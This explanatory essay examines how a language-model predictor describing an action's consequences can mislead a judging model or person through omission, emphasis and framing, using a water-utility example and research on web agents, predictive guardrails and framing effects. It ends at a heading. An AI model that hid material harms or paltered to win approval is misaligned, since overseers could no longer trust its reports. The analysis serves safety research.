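# Selective reporting by AI systems that predict the consequences of actions in prose

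## Splitting the evaluation of an action into prediction and judgement

Selective reporting is a failure in which an AI system's description of an action's consequences contains no false statements but leads the reader to a different verdict from the one that all the system's information would support. It can arise when developers split the evaluation of an action between a predictor and a judge. The predictor is a language model that writes a prose prediction of the action's consequences. The judge is another model, or a person, who reads the prediction and scores or approves the action. In the pure form of this split, the judge sees only the text, so if the predictor leaves out an expected consequence, that consequence has no effect on the decision.

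In this literature, an agent is a program built on a language model that acts for a user by clicking, typing, sending messages or running code. At each step it can usually choose among several actions. Here *a* is one candidate action, *d(a)* is the predictor's description of what *a* would lead to, and *J(d)* is the score the judge gives to a description *d*. The system computes *J(d(a))* for every candidate and carries out the action with the highest score. If there is only one candidate, the system carries it out when *J(d(a))* is above a threshold. Some systems also show the judge the action and the present situation, but the account of what would happen still comes from *d(a)*.

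An invented example, small enough to work out by hand, shows how much hangs on that text. A water utility serving 100,000 homes considers a new disinfectant. The predictor expects five consequences, and the judge, if it knew of them, would score them like this:

| Expected consequence | Judge's score |
|---|---|
| Money saved | +4 |
| Fewer taste complaints | +1 |
| Fewer by-products | +2 |
| Staff retraining | −1 |
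| Lead released from old pipes in 3,000 homes | −12 |

The judge adds up the scores and approves any plan with a total above zero. A description with all five consequences totals −6, so the judge rejects the plan. Without the line about lead, the total is +6 and the judge approves it. The shorter description is a selective report, although every sentence in it is true and the judge has weighed each one correctly.

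### Why developers separate the two jobs

Many actions can't be undone, so it is better to predict their consequences than to discover them by acting. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single shopping site has many of these, including submitting an order and changing privacy settings, so an agent can't explore by trial and error and backtrack after a mistake. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the motivating example of an agent that keeps buying a non-refundable flight ticket.

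Early evidence also suggested that language models judge outcomes better than they judge bare actions. Chae and colleagues gave several 2024 models ten candidate actions on a web page, one of which a human annotator had marked as right. GPT-4o picked the right action 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% of the time when the researchers also gave it the outcome of each action. Models were much worse at predicting outcomes themselves. In the same study, models asked to pick the true next page out of two were right 54.75% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

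A further attraction is that the predictor seems to need no values of its own. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that projects how a chatbot's advice might play out in society, and counts it as an advantage that the projecting model "doesn't need to be aligned", because it infers states and makes no decisions. But the system has to decide which events to report, and it relies on the model's ratings to do so. The model generates a branching graph of events, describes each one in short prose, and rates it for likelihood and severity. The system ranks the events by these ratings, keeps a limited number, and passes on a summary of the most critical ones, together with reactions from the affected groups.

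### A language model as value function

In 2023, when GPT-4 was new, Matthew Barnett drew a larger conclusion about the judge. Researchers had long thought it hard to specify human values in a form that a machine could optimise. They wanted a function that takes any outcome and returns its value, and Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close to supplying one. In his view, it could judge whether an outcome was good or bad about as reliably as an average person, "albeit in a text format", and its successors could serve as an adequate value function for a planner to maximise. His point was that people can read GPT-4's verdicts directly, whereas a system that merely understands human values might lie about its verdicts or withhold them. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes.

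A commenter replied that a function of this kind is still a proxy. Developers train language models to give answers that people approve of, so the function measures what people approve of when asked, and the specification problem reappears in the training procedure. A proxy can work well in ordinary use but diverge from its target when a planner searches hard for high scores. The commenter conceded that GPT-4's answers were sensible in practice and that later models would probably do better. The disagreement is about whether training leaves gaps between approval and value that are wide enough for a planner to find. Sensible answers to ordinary questions don't settle this, because a planner searches many candidates for the highest score.

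Both sides of that exchange were arguing about *J*, and neither asked where *d(a)* comes from. A language model can evaluate an outcome here only after something has described it in writing. Even if Barnett is entirely right about the judge, and the judge in the water utility's case has exactly the weights that a careful public-health official would choose, it will still approve the disinfectant if the description leaves out the lead. Barnett's worry about a system that stays silent also applies one step earlier, to the predictor.

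### Web agents that predict before they click

In working systems, the writer is another language model, or the same one under a different prompt. Two web agents from late 2024 established this design. One of them, WebDreamer (Gu et al.), begins each step by sampling several possible actions and discarding those that look irrelevant. In the paper's example, the remaining actions are clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics", and typing "Disk" into a text box. For each action, a language model writes a short description of its effects on the page. The model can then propose a follow-up action and describe its effects too. GPT-4o reads each predicted sequence and scores it as complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the system averages the scores over several samples. The agent clicks "Electronics", which scores highest at 0.8, and repeats the process on the real page that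 loads.

With GPT-4o as the predictor, this method succeeded more often than an agent that acted without looking ahead. The success rate rose from 17.6% to 23.6% on VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted sites, and from 26.0% to 37.0% on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites. Looking one step ahead was the most effective setting.

The second agent, which Chae and colleagues called WMA (for "world-model-augmented"), has three parts. A policy model proposes actions, a world model (the field's usual name for the predictor) predicts what each would change, and a value function scores the predictions. The predictor's training data are selective for innocent reasons. A full web page averages about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), and most of it stays the same after a click. So a program first compares the page before and after an action and lists the elements that the action updated, deleted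 or added. A language model then turns the list into prose "exclusively highlighting important state differences", and the predictor learns to mention whatever that model treats as important.

The loop has changed little since then, but it uses newer models. In *How To Train Your World Model* (2026), one language model proposes a ranked list of actions, a world model predicts the next observation for each action separately, and the first model scores the predictions. The system then takes the action with the best score. If any prediction is unusable, the agent skips the scoring and takes the action it ranked first. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a critic estimates the value of each predicted next state, and the system runs the predictor only when at least two candidate actions differ.

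*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) measures what the descriptions add. On the WebArena-Lite benchmark, GPT-4o completed 13.94% of tasks when it chose a single action at each step, 21.82% when it proposed five actions and ranked them, and 28.48% when it also had a description of each action's predicted outcome. Nearly half of the total gain therefore came from the descriptions, which is a good reason to expect developers to keep using them.

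*Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to negotiation rather than web browsing. Its opening example happens to show how leaving out a possibility can reverse a choice. A seller can ask for $90 or $80. If the prediction for each offer is only "the buyer may accept", which is true of both, $90 looks better. But the buyer accepts $90 with probability 0.6 and $80 with probability 0.9, so the expected revenues are $54 and $72, and the seller should ask for $80.

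One rival design omits the written prediction. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers agents that must choose which of several candidate programs to run. It defines a world-model selector as one that first predicts what running the programs would produce and then judges the prediction. Its alternative maps the candidates directly to a preference or a score, and learns from the rewards that programs earn when they run. This avoids selective reporting because the system writes no description of the outcome, but it also leaves people with no description to read. The method also needs a large record of actions and their rewards, which a water utility that changes its disinfectant once in twenty years does not have.

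### Predictive guardrails

While the web agents above use prediction to get more done, a predictive guardrail uses it to prevent harm. It forecasts an action's consequences and, if they look dangerous, blocks the action or sends it back for revision.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail for agents that operate a computer, aimed mainly at damage that appears late. For example, an agent might delete log files to tidy up, and someone might later need them for an audit. Changing the system's version of Python to make one project run can break the package manager and other services that depend on it. Before each action, the guardrail gives a language model the state of the screen, the candidate action, the user's task, recent steps, the current plan and a set of written safety policies. The model writes a short-term prediction of what will change on screen and a long-term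 prediction of how the action will affect the task. It then names the policies that the predicted consequences would violate and explains why. A fixed rule converts the violations into a risk score, and the action may proceed if the score is below a threshold. If no candidate is safe enough, the agent receives the predicted risks as guidance, revises its plan and tries again.

On OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for computer-using agents, the reported share of tasks in which the agent followed the policies rose from 87.0% to 99.0%. On WASP, which tests resistance to malicious instructions planted in web pages, it rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. A language model graded policy compliance. The design does not fully separate prediction from judgement, because a single model both predicts the consequences and names the violations. It also targets consequences that are risk-relevant under the given policies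 rather than a full forecast, so a harm that no policy mentions is less likely to be included. Chen and colleagues likewise trace failures partly to the quality of the policies.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) compared agents with no predictor, agents that could choose to consult one, and agents that had to pass every eligible action through a predictive gate. On digital office work, the gate raised safety adherence for all four models tested. GPT-5.6-Terra's adherence rose by 5.78 points, while its task completion fell by 4.66 points. On simulated household tasks, the gate raised the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe for one model and lowered it for the other three. Optional consultation had less effect. It lowered safety adherence on office work for two of the four models, and GPT-5.6-Terra never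 consulted the predictor on the household tasks.

The predictions were a weak point. Most actions are harmless, so a predictor could be accurate overall and still miss many of the dangerous ones. Zhao and colleagues tampered with the forecasts to test whether their content mattered. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised safety adherence by another 3.46 points and cut task completion by 10.49 points. The verdict of risky or not risky stayed the same, so the gate kept blocking the same kinds of action, but the agent lost the explanation that would have helped it find a safe alternative. When the researchers also reversed the verdict, safety adherence reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7, because an agent that gets so little done has few chances to break a rule.

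The most telling qualitative evidence on selective reporting comes from several recorded runs in which the agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of what it had already prepared, and went ahead without further checks. In one of them it was about to publish something. These runs are too few to show how common this is, but in each the agent treated the absence of a warning as evidence of safety. Separate experiments test whether judges in general notice that a fact is missing.

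### What the usual tests measure

Researchers mostly test these predictors for error, and the safeguards in the prompts also target error. For example, the scoring prompt in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) tells the judge that predictions are "uncertain suggestions, not facts". This is sensible advice about claims that may be false, but it doesn't help the judge with facts that the predictor left out.

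Some tests come closer to measuring omission. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a web predictor against the real changes on a page. Their reward was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted changes that really happened) with recall (the share of real changes that the model predicted). Recall penalises omissions, but to make the check possible, they replaced prose descriptions with exact lists of changed items, and every item counts the same. In the water utility example, the description that leaves out the lead has perfect precision and a recall of four out of five, for an F1 of about 0.89. A description that includes the lead but leaves out the taste complaints gets the same score, although the judge's total is +6 for the first description and −7 for the second.

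The other tests do not measure whether a description includes the most important consequences. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* observes that textual summaries "may omit" the one change that distinguishes an action from its alternatives. To counter this, it trains the predictor with a separate model that reads each description and picks which of two pages actually resulted. A description can pass by including a single distinguishing detail, even an unimportant one. Pham and colleagues reward their predictor partly for covering the responses that appeared in repeated simulations. This does encourage completeness, but it gives more weight to frequent responses, so including a rare and ruinous one adds little to the reward. When the agent chooses an action, it sees descriptions of only the two most likely responses, plus a figure for the remaining probability.

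Zhao and colleagues report risk recall, the share of dangerous actions that a predictor flags, which emphasizes the information most relevant to a safety judge. Risk recall may be low because the predictor failed to foresee harm, or because it foresaw the harm and left it out of the text. Better forecasting would fix the first problem but might not help with the second. To tell them apart, a tester has to compare the description with what the predictor expected, but these evaluations compare it with what happened.

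## Omission, emphasis and framing: how true sentences mislead a judge

The water utility's predictor can win approval with true sentences by leaving out the lead, mentioning it so briefly that a reader hardly notices it, or describing it so that it sounds harmless.

Omission means leaving out a consequence that the predictor expects:

> The new disinfectant will save the utility $400,000 a year. Customers will complain less about taste, and the water will contain fewer by-products. Staff will need two days of retraining.

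Someone who checks this text sentence by sentence will find that all four claims are true, but the check won't cover lead because the text never mentions it.

Emphasis means giving consequences more or less space, prominence or detail than their importance warrants:

> The new disinfectant will save the utility $400,000 a year. Most of this comes from the price of the chemical, which is a third lower, and the rest from fewer deliveries. The savings begin in the first month. The utility can keep its present tanks and pumps, so it has no building work to pay for. Over ten years the savings come to $4 million, enough to replace the pumps at two stations without raising bills. Customers will also complain less about taste, and the water will contain fewer by-products. Staff will need two days of retraining, and pipe chemistry in older premises will release some lead.

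Every sentence passes the check again, and the checker may even note that the description disclosed the lead. But the lead gets only 9 of the 108 words (8%), while the savings get 77 (71%). Ignoring plus and minus signs, the judge's own five scores add up to 20 points, with 12 for the lead and 4 for the savings. Space in proportion to those scores would give the lead 60% of the words and the savings 20%. The description also gives exact figures for the savings but only the word "some" for the lead.

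Framing means choosing, among true wordings of the same consequence, one that changes how the judge scores it:

> The new disinfectant will save the utility $400,000 a year, reduce complaints about taste and leave fewer by-products in the water. Staff will need two days of retraining. Old pipes can release lead, but 97% of homes are unaffected.

The checker can confirm the 97% figure, because 97,000 of the utility's 100,000 homes will get no lead from old pipes. The sentence "3,000 homes will have lead in their water" states the same fact.

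The judge in the original example would not be misled by that last description. It gives each consequence a fixed score, so it would work out that 3,000 homes are affected and take off 12 points whatever the wording. It would also ignore the three paragraphs on savings, as long as the text kept the number of homes. Only omission can mislead a judge like this. Emphasis and framing can mislead judges whose scores depend on how a text presents a fact, including people and many language models.

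*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) uses similar definitions to measure selection, emphasis and framing. Language models received six true facts about a decision, three favourable and three unfavourable, and wrote two concise summaries, one under neutral instructions and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. The selection score is the share of favourable facts that the summary includes minus the share of unfavourable ones. The emphasis score is (*T*⁺ − *T*⁻) / (*T*⁺ + *T*⁻), where *T*⁺ and *T*⁻ are the amounts of text about favourable and unfavourable facts. The framing score is the average of a language model's ratings of the included facts: +1 if the wording favours the goal, −1 if it works against it and 0 if it is neutral.

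By these formulas, the utility's first description has a selection score of 3/3 − 1/2 = 0.5, and the description with three paragraphs on savings has an emphasis score of (91 − 17) / (91 + 17), or about 0.69. But the selection score counts every fact the same, as does the F1 score used to train web predictors.

Across 160 scenarios and 12 model configurations, the goal hardly changed which facts the summaries included. The largest rise in the selection score was 0.03, whereas dropping a single unfavourable fact from one summary raises its score by 0.33. The framing score rose by 0.15 to 0.30, and favourable facts tended to move closer to the beginning. This doesn't show that omission is rare in practice, because a short summary has room for six facts, while a real action has far more than six expected consequences and a prediction has to leave most of them out.

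### What a reader infers from silence

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in the 1970s how people convey more than they state. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating with them, which includes giving as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more. Grice called this the maxim of quantity. A judge who asks what the disinfectant will do, and reads about money, taste, by-products and retraining, will therefore infer that nothing else important will happen. Fact checks miss this kind of inference, which Grice called an implicature, because no sentence states it.

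A writer can cancel an implicature. If the description began with "This covers running costs and taste only", it would contain no more information about lead, but the judge would have no reason to conclude that the pipes are safe.

In *Beware of deception*, Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues (2023) define a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally omits details that would significantly change its meaning. Their example is a headline announcing that electronic gadgets will be mandatory for a census but omitting that the government will supply them. To detect half-truths, they gave a classifier each claim together with an explanation from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, because the missing detail had to come from outside the claim.

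Paltering is the active use of true statements to create a false impression, as opposed to simply keeping quiet. Todd Rogers and other psychologists have studied it in negotiations. Suppose the judge asks whether the water will be safe, and the predictor replies that it will contain fewer by-products. The reply is true and sounds like an answer, so the judge stops asking.

### Where selective reporting ends

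If the predictor writes that no lead will enter the water, its description is false, and a fact check can catch it. Words of degree are harder to classify. Suppose the predictor thinks lead release is 90% likely but writes that it "is possible". The sentence is literally true, but by the maxim of quantity, a reader will assume that the writer had no grounds for a stronger word. This wording is best treated as framing, although a strict checker could reasonably mark the sentence as false.

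A predictor that never foresaw the lead has not reported selectively either, since it had nothing to disclose. The borderline case is a model that doesn't consider old pipes while writing the description but answers correctly when asked what the disinfectant does to them. It "expected" the lead only if that word includes what the model could have worked out if prompted, as well as what it did work out about this plan. This wider reading is hard to apply, because the right question can get a model to state almost any fact.

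Honest shortening leaves out things that don't affect the verdict. If the predictor drops the retraining from the full description, the total moves from −6 to −5 and the judge still rejects the plan. But cuts that are harmless one at a time can be harmful together. Suppose a different plan has one benefit worth +4 and five drawbacks worth −1 each, for a total of −1. Leaving out any one drawback brings the total to 0, which is still not enough for approval. If the predictor leaves out two, the total is +1 and the judge approves the plan.

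Text can also influence a judge without describing any outcome, for instance by flattering the judge or instructing it to approve the plan. A filter could delete such sentences without losing any information about the disinfectant. It is less clear whether a filter should delete "The state regulator has approved this product", which is some evidence that the product is safe but may also sway the judge by authority alone.

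### Whether intent matters

Most philosophers who define deception require an intention to deceive, according to a review by Heidenreich (2016), *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*. The same requirement appears in a formal definition of withholding information that Chiaki Sakama and colleagues proposed in 2010. Let *i* be the predictor, *j* the judge, and *p* the false claim that the water will stay free of lead:

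¬*C*ᵢⱼ¬*p* ∧ *B*ᵢ¬*p* ∧ *I*ᵢ*B*ⱼ*p*

Here *C* stands for communicating, *B* for believing and *I* for intending. The predictor believes that *p* is false, does not tell the judge so, and intends the judge to believe *p*. Without the intention term, the formula covers accidental omissions as well as deliberate ones. Sakama and Martin Caminada also listed eight forms of deception, each with and without intent. In one of them, the speaker's silence lets the listener go on believing something false, as with a judge who assumed from the start that tap water contains no lead.

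Researchers who study language models also disagree about intent. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) define deception as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts, so they have to measure deliberateness. They check whether a model consistently favours one kind of answer on equally difficult questions, and whether it answers hard questions wrongly but an easier, related question correctly. They acknowledge that neither sign is conclusive alone, because the first could be a systematic error and the second could be guessing.

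In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define deception as output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, whatever its cause. They distinguish fabrication, which is false content, from omission and from "pragmatic distortion", in which true statements mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implicature. All 50 benchmarks they surveyed tested fabrication, nine tested omission, and only three touched on pragmatic distortion.

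An omission has the same effect on the judge's verdict whether or not it is deliberate. A predictor that hides the lead to win approval can produce the same text as one that ran out of room, and in both cases the judge approves and the same 3,000 homes get lead in their water.

A report can change a judge's verdict without giving it any false beliefs. A judge who reads that 97% of homes are unaffected may correctly work out that 3% are affected and still approve a plan it would have rejected if the report had said "3,000 homes". A definition based on false beliefs would miss this case, so the definition of a selective report refers to the verdict instead.

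Intent matters when developers try to fix misleading output. Shi and colleagues argue that if it is a side effect of training, developers can reduce it by changing what the training rewards, but if a system misleads in order to reach a goal, they have to constrain the goal. A predictor that misleads to reach a goal might also look for omissions that a particular check would miss.

### Evidence that wording alone changes verdicts

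In a classic 1981 demonstration of framing, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. 72% chose the certain option. A second group was given the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under one option 400 people would certainly die, and under the other there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would. Only 22% chose the certain option.

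Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found effects of similar size in older models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. They used four scenarios with this structure, wording each one once as gains and once as losses. Under the loss wording, the models chose the certain option less often, by 27 to 79 percentage points depending on the model.

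They also tested whether more information would help by letting models read up to four of seven cards about the options before choosing. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap shrank from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's grew from 60 to 66. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so some of the improvement may come from their content rather than resistance to framing.

Newer models look better on some tests. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between simple gambles. Conversational models were highly sensitive to whether the choices were worded as gains or losses, but reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were not. The reasoning models included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

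The same model did much worse when asked for advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 scenarios about decisions in areas such as medicine and finance. Some prompts gave the chance of success and others gave the matching chance of failure, for example 80% and 20%, and the models could answer yes, no or uncertain. The wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases overall, 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33.4% for GPT-5. A likely reason the two studies' results differ is that a gamble with stated payoffs has an expected value, which a model can calculate whatever the wording. Most of the advice scenarios, like a decision about a town's water, have no such value to calculate.

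The wording turned a "yes" into a "no" in only 0.63% of cases. When the answer changed, it usually moved into or out of "uncertain". If the system acts only on a "yes", that change can still decide whether an action goes ahead. In 681 cases, a model answered "yes" when it read the chance of success and "uncertain" when it read the chance of failure.

These results don't show that the utility's "97%" would fool a judge. Zhang and colleagues tested chances of success between 20% and 80%, and the wording affected the models' risk ratings less as success became more likely. On a five-point scale, the loss wording raised the rating by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% and by 0.11 points when it was 80%.

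Wording can also change a judge's score without changing its choice. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a model called Jev a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value. Under loss wording, Jev still chose the certain outcome at least 94% of the time, but the probability it assigned to the gamble was on average 34 points higher than under gain wording. A tester who recorded only the choices would have seen almost no effect. In a system that ranks actions by score, such a shift could change the ranking when the scores are close.

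Models' moral judgements also vary with how a conflict is described. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range seen when the models judged the same post again. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%. Adding sentences that said other people blamed the narrator made the models blame the narrator more. Adding sentences in which narrators defended themselves often did the same, so a slanted description can hurt the case it is meant to help.

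Moralised wording had a still larger effect on one model in *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), a study of how models allocate medical care between two patients. The study compared neutral and moralised wordings of the same information about wealth, race or caring duties. GPT-5-mini changed its choice almost every time with the moralised wording. GPT-5.2 changed its choice less often, and the moralised wording increased its changes mainly when the information was about wealth. Moralised wording arguably conveys an opinion as well as a fact, so the study doesn't test framing alone.

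Some of the instability comes from the question rather than the description. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models whether they agreed that someone "should" or "should not" take a disputed action. Four small models endorsed the action 24% of the time when the question used "should". When it used "should not", they disagreed with the prohibition 77% of the time. Human coders found that counting this disagreement as endorsement overstated the models' support by 38%. In Oh and Demberg (2025), *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" affected the answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that rewording a judge's instructions without changing their meaning reversed its majority verdict on several of ten test items. The predictor can't exploit this instability if the developers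 write the question and keep it fixed, but the instability makes framing harder to measure, so a tester has to hold the question constant and run each description several times.

### What a change of wording can repair

Framing is the easiest of the three forms to undo, because the missing information can be worked out from the text. When Zhang and colleagues gave three models both the chance of success and the chance of failure, the share of answers that depended on the wording fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the rate at which answers varied when the wording was identical. Telling the models to look past the wording only reduced the share to 22.8%. *Framing Matters* (2026) also describes existing remedies, including instructions and step-by-step reasoning, as partial or limited to particular settings. So it seems better to rewrite the description than to ask the judge to be careful. In the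 utility example, an editor would add that 3% of homes are affected. To give the number as 3,000 homes, the editor would also need to know how many homes the utility serves.

An editor can partly correct emphasis by giving each consequence one line and putting the most serious first. This removes the effects of length and order, although someone has to decide which consequences are serious. The editor can't restore details the predictor left out. If the predictor wrote only that pipe chemistry "will release some lead", no rewording will reveal that 3,000 homes are affected.

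Rewording a description cannot restore what it omits. An editor who has only the four true claims about money, taste, by-products and retraining cannot learn about the lead by rearranging them. That information has to come from the predictor or another source.

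## What would make a description complete

If the predictor has to supply the missing facts, its developers must tell it how much to include. They could ask it to report every consequence or to cover every item on a checklist. They could also ask for a description complete enough that no single further fact would change the judge's verdict, or for one that leads the judge to the verdict it would reach if it knew everything the predictor knows. Only the last standard gives the right answer in every case, and nobody can apply it directly.

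### Listing every consequence

The consequences of an action continue indefinitely. A new disinfectant changes which trucks visit the utility, which changes the traffic on nearby roads, and so on. Each consequence can also be divided into smaller ones. "Lead in 3,000 homes" could become a list of addresses, then the amount of lead at each tap, then the effect on each resident.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, shows how fast such lists grow. A chess player has about 30 possible moves per turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are roughly 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, even though chess has a fixed board and fixed rules. Heylighen also imagines a planner that tries to list everything that could obstruct a factory, from termites to blackouts. The list is endless, and its items interact. For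 example, replacing wood with metal stops the termites but creates a risk of rust.

Limiting the list to what the predictor expects doesn't help much, since further questions would keep drawing out further expectations.

### Covering a fixed checklist

A program can confirm that a description has an entry under every heading of a finite checklist. Suppose the utility requires each plan to cover cost, taste, by-products and staffing. The description that leaves out the lead still passes, because it has an entry under all four headings and whoever wrote the list didn't think of old pipes. Adding a heading for pipes would fix this, but only someone who already knows about the problem would add one.

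Repairs to a checklist can go on for a long time. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for the greatest possible distance between her and the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that people can't predict which of their values they will need to judge an outcome until they see how it comes about. Anyone writing a checklist has the same difficulty, because each heading covers something they already knew to care about.

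Numerical cut-offs can also exclude important information. In 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court considered a case about a company that had received a few reports of people losing their sense of smell after using its cold remedy. As the law firm WilmerHale explains in *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases*, the Court refused to make statistical significance the test of whether investors needed to know. A checklist limited to statistically significant side effects could have missed those reports.

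The list could end with "anything else that matters". That entry would cover the lead, but a program can't check it, and developers would still have to define "matters".

### Testing one addition at a time

Another approach is to call a description complete if no single true addition would change the verdict. The description of the disinfectant fails this test, as it should, because adding the sentence about lead reverses the verdict.

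But the test passes some descriptions that mislead. Suppose a plan scores +6 as described, and the predictor has left out two harms worth −4 each. The description passes because adding either harm alone leaves the total at +2, and the judge still approves the plan. Adding both would bring the total to −2, and the judge would reject it. A description can omit any amount of harm and still pass, provided each omitted harm is small enough. For example, a description at +6 that omits a hundred harms worth −5 each passes because adding any one of them leaves the total at +1, even though adding them all would bring it to −494.

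The test also fails some descriptions that don't mislead. Suppose a harmless plan scores +6, and someone adds the true sentence "The process uses a toxic chemical", worth −10. The judge now rejects the plan at −4. If they then add that the dose is harmless, worth +10, the total returns to +6. The original description led to the right verdict, but it fails the test because adding only the first sentence would reverse that verdict.

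| What the description leaves out | Total as written | After one addition | After both | Result of the test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two harms, −4 each | +6 | +2 | −2 | Pass | Fail |
| Toxic chemical (−10), harmless dose (+10) | +6 | −4 | +6 | Fail | Pass |

The second row also shows that the value of a fact can depend on what else the judge knows, which the utility's simple table of scores doesn't capture. Learning that the dose is harmless is worth +10 only to a judge who has just read about a toxic chemical.

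A tester could try every combination of additions instead of one at a time. This would catch the two harms, but twenty omitted facts have 1,048,575 combinations, and the sentence about the toxic chemical would still get a harmless plan rejected. To prevent that, the tester would have to require that each addition include its proper context. But deciding how much context is proper requires knowing what makes an account complete, which the test was supposed to define. The tester can avoid this circularity only by adding everything the predictor expects at once.

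### A verdict gap of zero

Let *K(a)* be everything the predictor expects from action *a*, and let *J(K(a))* be the score the judge would give if it knew and understood all of it. The verdict gap is

*G* = *J(d(a))* − *J(K(a))*

and a description is complete when *G* = 0. For the description that leaves out the lead, the gap is 6 − (−6) = 12. For the plan with two omitted harms, it is 6 − (−2) = 8. For the harmless plan it is 6 − 6 = 0, so this definition classifies all three correctly.

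Statisticians use a similar idea, called sufficiency, for summaries of data. A summary *T(x)* of some data *x* is sufficient for an unknown quantity *θ* if the full data would tell you nothing more about *θ* once you have the summary:

*P*(*θ* | *T(x)*) = *P*(*θ* | *x*)

If you toss a coin 100 times to estimate how often it lands heads, you can record the number of heads and leave out the order. A description can likewise leave out some of what the predictor knows and still be complete. It has to preserve less than a statistical summary like the number of heads, because only the judge's score needs to stay the same.

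A summary is sufficient only for a particular question. The number of heads doesn't show whether the coin became more biased during the tosses. "Saves $400,000 a year" might be sufficient for a judge who cares only about the budget, but not for one who also cares about health. A description can also be sufficient for the verdict but not for other purposes. If the predictor omits a benefit worth +4 and a harm worth −4, the gap is zero, but an engineer who could have prevented the harm never learns about it.

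Most decisions don't need *G* to be exactly zero. Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Value-laden* suggests a looser standard for computer simulations of a human brain, which can't reproduce the brain's behaviour exactly. He calls a simulation adequate if the expected value of using its information is within a small margin *ε* of the expected value of using the real brain's. For a description, this would mean keeping *G* between −*ε* and +*ε*. The judge then reaches the right verdict on any plan whose full-knowledge score is more than *ε* away from the threshold. When a system compares two plans, one description may be too favourable and the other too harsh, so the ranking is reliable only if the full-knowledge scores differ by more than 2*ε*.

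Nobody can compute *J(K(a))* for a real action, because *K(a)* isn't available as a document, and a judge that could absorb all of it would not need a description. Researchers can compute the gap only in an artificial scenario where they have written all the facts themselves, as with the utility's five consequences. Otherwise they have to estimate it.

### Why the predictor needs to know the judge's values

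The shortest description with a verdict gap of zero is the verdict itself. If the predictor wrote only "You would score this plan −6", and the judge believed it, the judge would reach the right answer after one sentence. But the predictor would then have done the judging. Ordinary descriptions contain more facts than this, but writing a good one still takes some knowledge of what the judge cares about. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

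1. A description has to select, because no finite text can list every consequence.
2. Selecting well means keeping the material consequences, which are those that could change the verdict alone or together with others.
3. Whether a consequence is material depends on the judge's values as well as on the facts.
4. Therefore, a predictor that selects well needs a model of the judge's values.

The argument depends most on the third premise. *Value-laden* supports it with the example of a cancer cure that has side effects. If the cure raises a patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, that probably isn't very important. If it raises serotonin by 5% and noticeably changes the patient's emotions, most people would think it mattered a lot. A model could predict both changes perfectly without being able to pick out the one worth mentioning. Yudkowsky calls a category value-laden when nobody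 can apply it reliably without detailed knowledge of what people want, and "important side effect" is one of his examples.

Ranking consequences by their physical size cannot replace this knowledge. Suppose the disinfectant slightly changes the mineral content of the water in all 100,000 homes and releases lead in 3,000. If the predictor ranked consequences by the number of homes affected, it would put the mineral change ahead of the lead.

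The argument therefore counts against the claim by Sun and colleagues that a model which only projects events doesn't need to be aligned. However, the predictor's knowledge of the judge's scores can be fairly rough. It should mention the lead whether the judge would score it at −12 or −9. It needs more precise knowledge when the total is close to the threshold, or when many small consequences add up.

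### Knowing what matters without caring about it

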